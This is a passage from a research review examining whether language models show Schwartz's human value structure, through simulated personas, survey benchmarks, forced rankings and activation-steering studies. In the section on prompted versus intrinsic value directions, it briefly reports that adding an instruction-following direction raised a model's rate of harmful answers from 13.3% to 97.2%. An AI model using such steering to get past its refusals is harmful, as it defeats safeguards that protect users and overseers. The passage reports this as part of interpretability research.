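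The prompts with surnames are evidence against an explanation based only on the prompt's wording, because a surname shares no meaning with any of the items. The model could still give similar answers to similar items within a session, but something about the name would first have to influence an answer. That influence more likely comes from what the model has learned about how groups of people differ, including stereotypes.

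The models shift the values that the prompt doesn't mention, without being told to. This is good evidence that they have learned which values go together, but weak evidence of trade-offs, because a one-phrase prompt leaves nearly everything about the persona open, and a model can fill in the rest by inferring one trait from another.

### Different mixes of simulated people

Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether a more realistic mix of personas would bring the map closer to the human one. They gave seven models, from Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3-235B, a 40-item version of the questionnaire, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature 0.7. They drew simulated populations from these runs in five ways. Some of the mixes use an estimate by Witte and colleagues of how many people have each value as their dominant one. About 53% of people have no single dominant value.

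| Mix of simulated people | Average similarity to the human map |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of the ten value prompts | 79.4 |
| Human shares of each dominant value, leaving out people without one | 80.9 |
| Human shares, with the remaining 53% divided equally among the ten prompts | 81.8 |
| Human shares, with unprompted runs for the remaining 53% | 82.8 |
| Shares based on how well each prompt alone reproduces the human correlations | 78.8 |

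The similarity score is defined as 100 times one minus the misfit, so 82.8 corresponds to a misfit of 0.17. Unrelated maps of ten points would average about 17 on this scale, according to the formula above for random maps. Every mix therefore produced a clear circle. The choice of mix mattered little, since the averages for the mixes differed by only 4 points, compared with 12 points across the seven models (from 74.5 for GPT-OSS-20B to 86.7 for Mixtral).

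The derivation explains why the mix matters so little. Write $u_j=(\cos\theta_j,\sin\theta_j)$ for the position of value $j$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the prompts' positions on the same circle. With sine-shaped profiles and any mix of prompts,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j)=A^2\,u_i^{\top}\,\Sigma\,u_j$$

When equal shares of the personas prize each value, the correlations follow the cosine rule. An uneven mix stretches the circle into an ellipse, which changes the correlations but keeps the values in the same order. For example, if twice as many personas prized openness or conservation as prized self-enhancement or self-transcendence, the two values 45 degrees to either side of openness would correlate at 0.33 instead of 0. Only an extreme mix, such as one in which everyone prizes either openness or conservation, would flatten the circle into a line.

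Adding unprompted runs works differently. If they make up a share $w$ of the population, the covariance becomes

$$(1-w)\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{prompted}}+w\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{unprompted}}+w(1-w)\,d_i\,d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the gap between the average unprompted score and the average prompted score on value $j$. If the unprompted runs all gave the average persona's answers, only the first term would remain and every correlation would stay the same, even with $w$ at 0.53. The improvement from 80.9 to 82.8 must therefore come from the gaps or from variation among the unprompted runs. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that an unprompted model is the best stand-in for people without a dominant value. This may be true, but a gain of two points in the shape of a map is thin support. Mixtral did slightly better without these runs (88.4 against 87.4), although the other six models did best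 with them.

Yehudai and colleagues set the weights for the mix in the table's last row by comparing the correlations across runs of each value prompt with the human correlations. All runs of a prompt state the same value, so differences between prompts can't produce the correlations across them. These correlations come closer to a within-person relation than anything in the population maps, though runs of one prompt may still amount to different people. The paper uses the comparisons only to set the weights, and the resulting mix had the lowest average similarity.

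The models also reproduced many of the human correlations between values and behaviour. The researchers correlated each value with measures such as donating to charity or helping others, then correlated the resulting table with the human one. The correlation between the two tables averaged 0.78 for a game in which participants could keep money or give it away, and 0.39 for a questionnaire on helpfulness. Each model answered the value and behaviour questionnaires in separate runs that shared only the persona's prompt, so the correlations between values and behaviour can reflect only differences between prompts.

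In another condition, the prompt replaced the persona description with a value questionnaire completed in an earlier run. GPT-OSS-120B's average match to the human pattern across the behaviours rose slightly, from 65.6 with the description to 67.6 with the questionnaire, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 56.4 to 16.8. So some models can infer from forty ratings how such a person would behave, while others mostly fail. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states and warn against mistaking these patterns for moral agency.

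### How simulated populations differ from real ones

A good match between two maps is weak evidence of the size of the correlations, because ordinal MDS uses only their ranking and Procrustes rotation ignores scale. The comparison of value–behaviour tables has the same limitation. A simulated population could therefore score well in both studies and still have far stronger oppositions between values than any human population.

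Recent work on political surveys suggests this is a real possibility. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of each participant in three US surveys and had them answer as that person. Compared with the real participants' answers, the models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. Simulated members of the same party also varied less, with standard deviations between 41% and 91% of the human ones.

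GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the furthest from the human figures on all these measures. It was also the only one to answer all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. For Qwen and Gemma, Bang and colleagues drew each answer separately from the model's probabilities. For a given persona, these answers are independent, so the within-person covariance is zero. The excess correlation in these two models therefore comes entirely from differences between personas.

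Researchers often try to make simulated people more varied by raising the temperature, asking for diverse opinions or adding life stories. Bang and colleagues found that these methods weaken the correlations, but only by making the answers more random. Real participants mostly gave the same answers ten days later, while Qwen's personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people when these methods were used. Bang and colleagues measure consistency as the share of variance between personas ($\eta^2$ in Robinson's equation). More noise lowers this share and pulls the pooled correlation toward zero, but the correlation between the personas' average answers can stay as exaggerated as before.

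Their own method gives each persona some lasting peculiarities, including ratings of six of Schwartz's values. They draw these ratings independently, so a persona who prizes tradition is no less likely than any other to prize self-direction. At equal consistency, this method came closer to the human correlations than any alternative, for both Qwen and Gemma and in all three surveys. The personas evidently didn't need a human-like value structure for their opinions to correlate realistically. This isn't evidence against the value circle, though, because the questions were about politics.

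The problem also appears outside American politics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models against the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about their work. The models usually got the direction of the relationships right, but a simulated person's answers varied too little from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19 for real people. If answers about values were compressed in the same way, a simulated person's favourite value would stand out less from the rest.

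They also scored how closely each simulated sample matched the real one on six aspects, including correlations and reliability. The best model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces the answers to each question and the correlations between questions without using the questions' meaning, scored 0.82. The simulated samples also showed spurious relationships, with statistically significant results for four of seven indirect effects that were absent in the human sample.

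In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small model, phi-3, answer like ten groups of people, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared persona prompts with extra training on posts by members of each group. The trained versions came closer to how each group answers single questions in the World Values Survey. The prompts did marginally better on the correlations between questions, but neither method came close to the human correlations.

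Williams and colleagues calculated these correlations from the groups' average answers, so the correlations describe differences between groups, as Robinson's correlations across states did. They also estimated 18,528 correlations between 193 questions from only ten rows. A correlation from ten independent rows has a standard error of about 0.33 when the true value is zero, and these rows are not independent because the groups overlap. Their result gives reason for caution about simulated groups, but it doesn't show how well the models capture differences between individuals.

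Too little variation among simulated participants can also exaggerate the results of experiments. Researchers usually report an experiment's effect as the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation doubles the reported effect. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, review several studies in which simulated participants produced inflated effects. They trained a model called Chiron on human questionnaires and writing, and on artificial participants whose answers match the averages, standard deviations and effects in published experiments. On new experiments, Chiron's effect sizes were off by 0.22 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general-purpose models.

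This kind of training may eventually produce simulated populations with realistic value correlations, but it would make evidence about whose values a model expresses harder to interpret. The training rewards the model for reproducing statistics about many people, so a value circle in such a population would be a sign that the training had worked.

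## Value correlations computed across models, prompts and human raters

Researchers have computed value structures across different prompts and different models, as well as across real or simulated people. One benchmark uses correlations among human raters to interpret a model's answers. What a correlation implies about a single model depends on which of these it was computed from.

### Value words in text from different prompts

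Fischer, Luczak-Roesch and Karl made an early attempt using word counts in *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023). They asked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, to elaborate on the 57 questionnaire items, on definitions of the nineteen values and on the values' bare names. They ran each prompt five times and counted words in the responses using a dictionary that assigns 1,068 words to the ten original values, with "danger", for example, counting toward security.

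On average, about 42% of the value words in a text belonged to the value in its prompt, compared with 10% expected by chance. Fischer and colleagues then correlated the counts across prompts and made an MDS map. The map's overall similarity to Schwartz's circle was 0.92 to 0.93, above the 0.85 that usually counts as a match. But the second dimension on its own scored only 0.41 to 0.53, and universalism landed near conformity and security. The dictionary may be partly responsible, because it counts "society" and "social" as universalism words, and a text about a safe society will also contain them.

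A positive correlation here means that texts on the same topics use both sets of words. ChatGPT was explaining the values, not rating their importance to itself, and an encyclopedia with an article on each value might produce a similar map. Fischer and colleagues ask whether associations between words could explain the value content without any underlying motives.

### Models as respondents

Later work treats models as survey respondents. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, wanted a list of values that came from models' own writing instead of from Schwartz. Their method has five steps:

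1. A program splits a large collection of model-written answers into short statements that express values.
2. A second program names the values behind each statement. Merging near-duplicates leaves 123 values.
3. Each of 33 models answers 123 requests for advice, one written for each value, under 21 different instructions. This gives 693 "subjects".
4. A third program scores every subject on every value from its answers.
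5. The researchers correlate the 123 values across the 693 subjects and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for a few weighted sums of the scores that capture most of the variation.

The result was five factors. Ye and colleagues also scored the subjects on Schwartz's ten values and correlated the two sets of scores.

| Factor | Highest correlations | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
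| Social responsibility | Benevolence 0.645, universalism 0.412 | Power −0.351 |
| Risk-taking | Self-direction 0.595, stimulation 0.584 | Security −0.779 |
| Rule-following | Security 0.624, conformity 0.424 | Self-direction −0.356 |
| Self-competence | Achievement 0.655, stimulation 0.310 | Conformity −0.133 |
| Rationality | Universalism 0.465, security 0.211 | Hedonism −0.272 |

This pattern closely resembles Schwartz's opposition between openness and conservation, but the factors overlap with his values by construction. Stability, safety and conformity count negatively toward risk-taking, so its correlation of −0.779 with security partly reflects how the factor is defined. Similarly, one of the six values that make up self-competence is achievement, which is also one of Schwartz's values.

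The scoring program may add to the effect, because it scores every value using all of a subject's answers. If a model advises someone to keep a steady job, that sentence can raise its score for stability and lower its score for adventure. The two values will then correlate negatively because the scores depend on the meanings of the words, regardless of what the model would give up for either value.

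Each of the 693 subjects is a model given one of 21 instructions. Twenty of the instructions tell the model which value to hold, such as "having an exciting life", in phrases that Ye and colleagues took from Rozen's experiment. The pooled correlations therefore mix differences between models with differences between instructions, and differences between instructions can produce oppositions between values, as simulated people do. Ye and colleagues don't report the two separately, so it's unclear whether −0.779 describes how models differ from each other.

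Even the comparison across models has fewer than 33 independent cases, because seven of the 33 models are Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes and four are versions of Tulu 2.

Ye and colleagues argue that their five factors describe language models better than Schwartz's values do. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90, their factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. On a second measure, where lower is better, Schwartz's four groups scored better than the five factors, at 0.10 against 0.12. None of the three structures fits well. Ye and colleagues derived their factors from half the data and tested them on the other half, but any such split puts the same language models or the same instructions in both halves.

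Ye and colleagues also point out that rationality correlates below 0.5 with each of Schwartz's values. They interpret this as a divergence between models and humans, consistent with models being more rational. But the average rationality of models doesn't show which values correlate with it, and they scored no humans on the 123 values.

Correlations across models are useful for comparing models, for example when a developer is choosing between them. A simple classifier picked the safer of two models 87% of the time using the five factors and 81% of the time using Schwartz's four groups. The standard deviations were 9 and 15 points, so the advantage of the five factors is uncertain.

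A correlation between two values across models doesn't show how any one model handles a conflict between them. Suppose safety training makes models both more caring and more likely to follow rules, and some models have had more of it than others. Caring and rule-following will then correlate positively across models, as social responsibility and rule-following do in Ye and colleagues' data. Each model may still have to choose between them when a nurse asks whether to break a hospital rule to comfort a patient.

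### Human raters as the answer key

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) use correlations in *Value Portrait* to decide which value an item measures. They collected 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, Reddit users or the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. About 46 people rated each reply by how similar it was to their own thoughts, and all 681 participants filled in the 21-item PVQ.

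Han and colleagues count a reply as an item for a value if human raters' ratings of it correlated at 0.3 or more with their scores on that value, with p below 0.05. To score a model, they have it rate the same replies, then average its ratings over each value's items and center the results. The 44 models they tested mostly scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on tradition, power and achievement.

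The argument for this method is that a reply that seems to express a value may not appeal to people who hold that value. Han and colleagues took 20 items from each of two older datasets, where annotators or language models had labeled each text with the value it expresses. Only one item from the first dataset and two from the second correlated with their labeled value. The test is stricter than it looks, because with 40 raters an item with a true correlation of 0.3 would miss the cutoff about half the time.

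The same small samples also produce false matches. With 46 raters, a correlation beyond 0.3 in either direction occurs by chance about 4% of the time. Han and colleagues tested 520 replies against ten values, so about 220 of the 5,200 correlations would pass that threshold even if the replies were unrelated to the values. They found 549 that passed, so most of the matches are probably real, but many may not be.

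Han and colleagues cite distances on the value circle as support. When a reply correlated with two values in the same direction, those values were on average 1.59 steps apart, compared with 3.54 when the correlations ran in opposite directions and 2.78 for two values picked at random. But random ratings would show this pattern too. If raters who value universalism also tend to value benevolence, anything that happens to correlate with one will tend to correlate with the other. The pattern therefore confirms only that the raters' own values form a circle.

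In one of their examples, someone asks what to do about feeling lonely, and the reply suggests getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. Among the raters, liking this reply correlated at 0.49 with achievement, 0.37 with power and −0.34 with benevolence. Ambitious people may think of old friends as a network, or the correlations may be due to chance. Either way, a model that agrees with the reply because it is ordinary good advice is scored as valuing achievement and power.

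Scores mean the same thing in models as in people only if each item relates to its value in the same way in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and human data alone can't establish it for models. Han and colleagues report that items for the same value rise and fall together across models, with a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.76 to 0.96. But models differ greatly in how readily they agree with any statement. On the personality items in the same benchmark, the September 2024 version of Mistral Small averaged about 2 out of 6 and the January 2025 version nearly 4. These differences will make almost any set of items look reliable unless researchers correct for them first, and Han and colleagues don't report doing so for this calculation.

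Their steering experiment is a better test because it changes one model instead of comparing many. When Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to prioritize universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, the named value rose most. When they did the same for benevolence, it rose by only 0.11, while security rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. It seems at least as likely that some items measure benevolence in people but not in GPT-4o, or that the model already rated those items so highly that the ratings could not rise much.

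### The same profile at different strengths

The scores Han and colleagues list for 27 of their models indicate how a map of the values would look, though they don't make such a map themselves. Across these models, security and self-direction correlate at about 0.69, although they sit directly opposite each other on Schwartz's circle. Security and tradition, which both belong to conservation, correlate at about −0.37.

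It would be wrong to conclude that these models feel no tension between safety and freedom. Most of them have a similar profile and differ in how strongly they express it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores all lie between −0.03 and 0.07, while those of o3-mini run from −0.50 to 0.82. Suppose every model shares one profile, with centered score $p_j$ on value $j$, and model $m$ expresses it with strength $A_m$. Then

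$$x_{mj}=A_m\,p_j,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(x_i,x_j)=\operatorname{Var}(A)\,p_i\,p_j$$

Any two values that models generally favour will correlate at +1, and a favoured value will correlate at −1 with a disfavoured one. Noise and real differences between models weaken these correlations, but the pattern remains. In these scores, security and self-direction average 0.26 and 0.31 and tradition averages −0.35, so the signs match the formula's predictions.

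The strength $A_m$ may have little to do with values. Han and colleagues averaged each model's answers over six prompts, three of which listed the answer options in reverse. A model that always chose the first option would average 3.5 on every item and score zero on every value. A correlation across models could therefore come largely from differences in how much each model's answers depended on the content of the questions, and it could be positive or negative regardless of the trade-offs within any one model.

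### Ranking statements against each other

In all the studies described so far, a model can endorse everything. Q methodology, introduced by the psychologist William Stephenson, prevents this by making each respondent sort a set of statements into columns of fixed size. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, scored from −4 to +4. The two end columns held eight statements each, and the middle column held 28.

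The method also turns the usual calculation on its side. Instead of asking how two values go together across people, it asks how similarly two people sorted the statements. Every sort has an average of 0 and the same spread, so if $s_{pi}$ is the column in which person $p$ put statement $i$, the correlation between persons $p$ and $q$ is simply

$$C_{pq}=\frac{1}{640}\sum_{i=1}^{140}s_{pi}\,s_{qi}$$

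where 640 is the sum of the squared column scores in any one sort. People whose sorts correlate highly share a viewpoint. Zheng and colleagues found three viewpoints, which they call empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8) and liberty and accountability (5).

A high $C_{pq}$ shows that two people have similar priorities, but not which values conflict for either of them. Correlating respondents does keep each respondent's ranking intact, so a single sort from a single model is a usable result. One could check that sort for the shape Schwartz's theory predicts, as Gollan and Witte's method does for a person.

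Zheng and colleagues ran each model ten times at each of two temperatures, for 240 sorts in all. A statement's human coordinates are its places in the three viewpoints, while its model coordinates come from PCA on the ten runs. PCA normally subtracts each statement's average first, so a statement that a model puts at the top every time contributes nothing. The model coordinates would then describe which statements moved together from run to run, whereas the human coordinates describe what people put first.

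The comparison is hard to interpret when a model's sorts barely vary. After Procrustes rotation, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest scores, both 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.07 at temperature 0, but its ten sorts correlated at 0.997 with each other, so its coordinates came from the few statements that shifted. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave the same sort every time, so they have no score. Zheng and colleagues rightly treat these cases as undefined instead of as bad matches. Rozen's maps had the same problem with the basic prompt.

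They also compared each model's average sort with the closest human viewpoint, which needs no variation between runs. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest 0.33. The models might have quite unusual priorities, but the rankings may not reflect settled priorities in the first place. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0. Single runs of the original prompt correlated at 0.47, so averages of three runs, the number they used for each wording, should correlate at about

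$$\frac{3\times0.47}{1+2\times0.47}\approx0.73$$

if the wording made no difference. Ranking 140 statements in one answer is also a difficult clerical task. A model that returned the statements in the order it received them would look perfectly consistent.

Forced ranking prevents respondents from agreeing with everything, and it separates values that a model would otherwise give the same top rating, as GPT-4 did in Rozen's experiment. But it also imposes an order on statements that a respondent is indifferent between. Because it records only the order, a model that slightly prefers honesty to kindness can produce the same ranking as one that would sacrifice any amount of kindness for honesty.

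Like centering, it makes correlations more negative. With 140 statements, the average correlation falls only to −1/139, or about −0.007, but the effect grows when a researcher combines the statements into a few broad values.

The choice of statements also limits the results. Zheng and colleagues used Schwartz's nineteen values as a framework, but 42 of the 140 statements express concern for all people's welfare, one expresses hedonism, and none expresses stimulation, humility or power over resources. The study therefore can't measure how respondents weigh security against excitement.

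## What value directions inside a network show

Questionnaires and rankings measure only what a model writes. Researchers can also examine the activations that produce its answers, amplify one value there, and check what happens to the others. This evidence comes from a single network, so researchers don't have to decide which personas or models count as respondents.

### Finding a direction and adding it back

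A language model processes text in layers. Each layer reads a list of several thousand activations, called the residual stream, and updates it by adding its output. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents many concepts as directions, which are fixed patterns of increases and decreases across the list. Moving further along a direction represents more of the concept.

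To find a value direction for security, a researcher runs the network on texts that express security and on others that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_{\text{security}}=\bar a_{\text{expressed}}-\bar a_{\text{not expressed}}$$

If a network had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for the first set and (1, 2) for the second, the direction would be (2, −1). Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the network writes:

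$$a^{*}=a+\alpha\,v$$

With $\alpha=2$, activations of (1, 1) would become (5, −1). The network's weights stay the same, and the prompt needn't mention security. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) applies the method to individual users, with one vector for each of Schwartz's values. Each vector comes from pairs of replies in which only one reply strongly expresses the value, and the researchers add the vectors for the values they select to the model's activations.

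### Values with and without a prompt

A model may express a value because a prompt tells it to, or without being told to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) call the first prompted expression and the second intrinsic expression, and they extracted a separate direction for each.

The study used 26,334 opening questions that people had put to chatbots. In the intrinsic condition, the model answered with no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). In the prompted condition, a system prompt defined one of Schwartz's ten values and told the model to prioritize it. GPT-4o-mini then labeled whether each answer expressed the value, and agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time on a sample of 300. Subtracting the averages for the two groups of answers gave two directions per value, one for each condition.

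The "intrinsic" direction for achievement separates kinds of answers, and partly kinds of questions, so the model needn't be committed to achievement to have it. For example, one answer labeled as expressing achievement tells a user how to get a higher salary, and one labeled as not expressing it tells another user how to stop judging themselves by their productivity. Both are helpful answers to the question asked.

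To find what the two directions for a value have in common, Han and colleagues used singular value decomposition. If both directions have length 1 and the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, this amounts to

$$u_{\text{shared}}\propto v_{\text{intrinsic}}+v_{\text{prompted}},\qquad u_{\text{differing}}\propto v_{\text{intrinsic}}-v_{\text{prompted}}$$

If one direction is longer, the shared axis lies closer to it. Some steering tests instead used what was left of each direction after removing the part that lay along the other. The table shows how much steering raised the target value's score in Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the ten values.

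| Direction added | Questionnaire in English (six-point scale) | Questionnaire, average of five languages | Free-form answers, average of five languages (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 |

All the directions came from English answers, so their effect in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean can't depend on English words alone. The questionnaire gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Han and colleagues chose which layer to steer by its questionnaire scores. They also used the strongest steering that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than 5 points. But the directions also worked on other material, including 2,973 written dilemmas.

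The method was less reliable in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the weaker of two steering strengths, the intrinsic directions raised questionnaire scores by 0.80 in English but lowered them in the other four languages, by as much as 1.61 in Korean. In Llama 3.1 8B, they raised scores in all five languages at that strength.

A direction that separates texts well isn't necessarily the best one for steering. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on the same activations that identified answers expressing a value with an F1 score of about 0.95. But steering along the classifier's direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 1.72 in the intrinsic condition, while steering along the difference between averages at the same strength raised them by 2.41.

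The difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions seems to have little to do with any particular value. For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding the average difference to Llama's activations raised the success rate of one set of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 13.3% to 97.2%. So a prompted value direction contains a general tendency to follow instructions along with the value itself. In experiments on simulated people, a persona's high score on power may therefore partly reflect how readily the model obeys a prompt.

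### A circle among the directions

Han and colleagues then tested whether the ten shared axes in Qwen2.5-7B form Schwartz's circle. In a PCA of the axes from one middle layer, the first two components explained 72.5% of the variance, and the values clustered by higher-order group. For ten unrelated directions in a space this large, the figure would be only about 22%, because their variance would spread almost evenly over nine dimensions.

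They also used Procrustes analysis to compare the map with Schwartz's circle, and reported an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the four higher-order groups. This is weak evidence if they used one point per group, because four random points match the corners of a square with an average $R^2$ of 0.5 and exceed 0.6 about a third of the time. The match for the ten separate values is more convincing, since it was significantly better than random baselines.

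The differing axes did not recover the circle. This control shows that the procedure doesn't produce a circle from just any ten directions taken from these answers, but not why the shared axes form one.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) studied the angles between value directions in more models and with more methods for finding the directions. They used a twenty-value version of Schwartz's theory and built about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a value and one meant to be neutral. They subtracted the average of all twenty directions from each one, then calculated the cosine between each of the 190 pairs. Finally, they correlated these cosines with the ones the theory predicts for values spaced evenly around a circle.

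The table gives this correlation for Qwen3.5-9B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a network into an assistant. The last column shows how much more often the steered model chose the answer expressing the target value.

| How the direction was found | Match to the circle before tuning | Match after tuning | Steering gain before tuning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
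| Average activations, with no contrast | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Difference between sparse features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Trained to make the target answer likelier (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Trained on preferences between answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |

Even the best match, 0.51, leaves about three quarters of the variation in the cosines unexplained. Abootorabi and colleagues give it a p-value below $10^{-13}$, but that calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent when they all come from the same twenty directions. Subtracting the average direction also lowers the cosines, as centering does with ratings, but with twenty directions it lowers them by only about 0.05 on average.

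The two trained methods steered the model nearly as well, but their directions showed hardly any trace of the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues suspect that these methods find shortcuts, since any direction that changes the answer meets the training objective. Either way, the measured angle between security and stimulation depends on the method used.

The weaker match after instruction tuning makes it harder to support reading the circle as the assistant's own conflicts. The circle was clearest in the version trained only to continue text by many authors. Among the untuned Qwen3.5 models, it also became clearer with size, with the match rising from 0.25 in the smallest model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. This suggests that the pattern comes from pretraining, although tuning might change how the network represents conflicts without removing them.

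### What the angle measures

The cosine between two value directions measures how far adding one moves the activations along the other. If security and stimulation have a cosine of −0.5, adding one unit of security moves the activations half a unit backward along stimulation. Adding one unit of each moves the activations a total distance of 1, compared with 1.41 if the directions were at right angles. A user who cares about two opposing values would therefore get weaker steering from the sum, purely because the directions partly cancel.

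The cosine between two value directions differs from a between-person correlation because it involves no sample of people. It also differs from a within-person trade-off because measuring an angle doesn't require anyone to give up one value for another. But if two values are correlated across the texts used to find the directions, that correlation can still affect the directions through the texts' labels.

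Suppose each value has its own pattern of activation, $w_s$, with all the patterns equally long and at right angles. Suppose also that an answer's activations are the sum of the patterns for the values it expresses. Subtracting averages then gives

$$v_s=w_s+\sum_{k\neq s}\beta_{ks}\,w_k$$

where $\beta_{ks}$ is how much more often answers express value $k$ when they express value $s$ than when they don't. With only two values that are equally common, $\beta$ is their correlation $r$ across answers, and the cosine between their directions is

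$$\cos\theta=\frac{2r}{1+r^2}$$

A correlation of 0.5 becomes a cosine of 0.8, and a correlation of −0.3 becomes a cosine of −0.55. The directions would look closely related or opposed even though the network represents the two values independently. For example, if answers to questions about careers tend to express both achievement and power, the directions for those two values will be close together.

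Abootorabi and colleagues tested how much overlapping labels matter. Most of their texts came from arguments that could carry several value labels, so they repeated the analysis on a set in which about half had only one. For Qwen, the match to the circle fell from 0.46 to 0.32 with the difference between averages and from 0.51 to 0.31 with sparse features. For Llama, it fell from 0.50 to 0.43 and from 0.42 to 0.34, respectively. They note that the match for plain average activations also fell, and they attribute part of the decline to the different mix of texts. The formula predicts some decline when labels overlap less, but overlap probably doesn't fully explain the match, because much of it remained.

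The circle could then reflect word meanings, types of persona or competing motives. These explanations correspond roughly to three of the four sources of a value circle described earlier, and they lead to different predictions.

| Reading of the angles | Same analysis on text embeddings | What else changes when one value is amplified | The opposite value as the prompt describes the persona more fully |
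|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | Gives the same circle | Answers with similar wording or topics | Falls only where the wording contrasts |
| Types of persona | Gives part of the circle | Other traits common among people who hold the value, such as their politics or style | Falls less and less |
| Competing motives | Gives a weaker circle | Mainly choices in which the two values conflict | Keeps falling |

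The embedding comparison is the easiest to run. A researcher would embed the same answers, subtract the same averages, and compare the resulting angles with those inside the network. Random directions are too weak a baseline, because embeddings of the questionnaire items already recover Schwartz's dimensions.

Let $r_{NT}$ be the correlation between the network's cosines and the theory's, $r_{ET}$ the same for the embeddings, and $r_{NE}$ the correlation between network and embeddings. What the network adds is the partial correlation

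$$r_{NT\cdot E}=\frac{r_{NT}-r_{NE}\,r_{ET}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NE}^2)(1-r_{ET}^2)}}$$

If network and embeddings both matched the theory at 0.5 and matched each other at 0.8, only 0.19 would remain.

Paraphrasing can't replace this control, because it preserves meaning. When Abootorabi and colleagues had another model reword every question and answer, the match for the difference between averages in Qwen stayed at 0.46. They reasonably take this as evidence against an explanation based on surface wording, but it doesn't exclude the word-meaning reading. The steering results in five languages don't exclude it either, because translation also preserves meaning. For personality traits, Hsu and colleagues found that controlling for similar wording hardly reduced the match between activations and human correlations, so the circle might hold up under the embedding test too.

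*Dual Mechanisms* gives some support to the persona reading. Han and colleagues compared their directions in Qwen2.5-7B with persona vectors, which other researchers had extracted by prompting a model to show a character trait. The intrinsic direction for benevolence had a cosine of 0.31 with altruism and 0.37 with forgiveness, while the direction for power had cosines of 0.03 and −0.21 with the same two vectors. So the benevolence direction also points toward a forgiving character. But forgiveness is close in meaning to benevolence, and a better test would use a trait that benevolent people often have but that isn't part of the definition.

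### Does the opposite value fall?

Steering can provide causal evidence, which angles can't. The angle doesn't determine the result of steering, because later layers process the activations before the model writes anything. Let $f_b(a)$ be how strongly the output expresses value $b$ when the activations are $a$. For a small amount $\alpha$ of value $a$'s direction, the change in $b$ is approximately

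$$\Delta f_b\approx\alpha\,v_a\cdot\nabla f_b$$

where $\nabla f_b$ is the direction in which the output's expression of $b$ increases fastest. This needn't be the same as $v_b$. Amplifying $a$ can therefore lower $b$ even though amplifying $b$ raises $a$, whereas the cosine between them is the same in both orders.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread, and the effect of steering one behavior on another often differed from the effect in reverse. The similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in how strongly the behaviors affected each other. Like similarity, distance on a value circle is the same both ways, so no arrangement of points could fully represent these effects.

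Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each of their twenty values and measured the effect on the other nineteen. With directions based on differences between activations, the effect was generally more positive on values closer to the target on the circle than on distant ones. They describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones, but their calculation doesn't establish suppression, because they subtracted the average effect of each direction and the average change in each measured value. Suppose steering toward security raised conformity by 10 points and stimulation by 2, against an average effect of 6. Subtracting that average would give conformity +4 and stimulation −4, even though both rose.

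Their test also never makes the model choose between opposing values. Each question pairs an answer that expresses one value with an answer meant to be neutral, so a steered model could favor the security answer on one question and the stimulation answer on the next. They don't describe giving the model a persona either, so steering could have changed only the kind of person the model was writing as.

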